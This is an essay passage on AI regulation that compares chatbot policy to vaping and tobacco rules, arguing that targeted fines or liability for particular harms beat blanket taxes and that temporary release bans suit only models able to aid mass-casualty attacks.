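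Warnings and restrictions that are too weak or too strong can both lead to deaths. In 2019 a lung illness linked to vaping put more than 2,000 Americans in hospital and killed dozens. Health officials at first advised people to consider avoiding all e-cigarettes, which was reasonable while the cause was unknown. Investigators then traced most cases to an additive in illicit cannabis products. Smokers who remembered only the first warning may have decided that cigarettes were safer. Restrictions on vaping may also increase smoking. Akter and colleagues linked flavour bans to less e-cigarette use but could not tell whether the bans raised or lowered smoking. One study they included linked vaping restrictions to higher cigarette consumption.

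Regulators could make the same mistake with AI by dismissing a safer product because of who made it. If a developer says its new model handles suicidal users better than the old one, the developer benefits from that claim, which is a reason to have outsiders test it. But rejecting the model without a test could leave people with the worse one. Barring teenagers from the large companies' chatbots might also send some to downloadable models with no safeguards.

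### Taxing or banning a useful technology

A cigarette tax works well because nearly all smoking is harmful, so almost any reduction improves health. A similar tax on chatbots could do more harm than good. Suppose that one in every 1,000 conversations does $20 of harm, and a tax reduces all conversations by 10%. For each 1,000 conversations, the tax prevents $2 of harm on average, but it also prevents 100 conversations. If those were worth even 10 cents each to users, users lose $10. A rule that halved the number of harmful conversations would prevent $10 of harm without affecting nearly all the others.

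The same reasoning favours fines or liability for particular harms over a charge on every use. The reasoning is weaker for products whose main purpose is the problem. If a companion app earns money by making lonely teenagers feel guilty about leaving, a better-designed app could provide most of its benefits, so users would lose little from a ban on that practice.

The usefulness of AI does not rule out limits on the most dangerous models. Governments restrict explosives and some medicines, though both are useful, because a few uses can do enormous damage. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people, the harm from a single misuse could outweigh the benefits of millions of ordinary conversations. A temporary ban on releasing it might be sensible. The developer could get the ban lifted by showing that its safeguards work, whereas a cigarette company has no comparable way to make its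 product acceptable.
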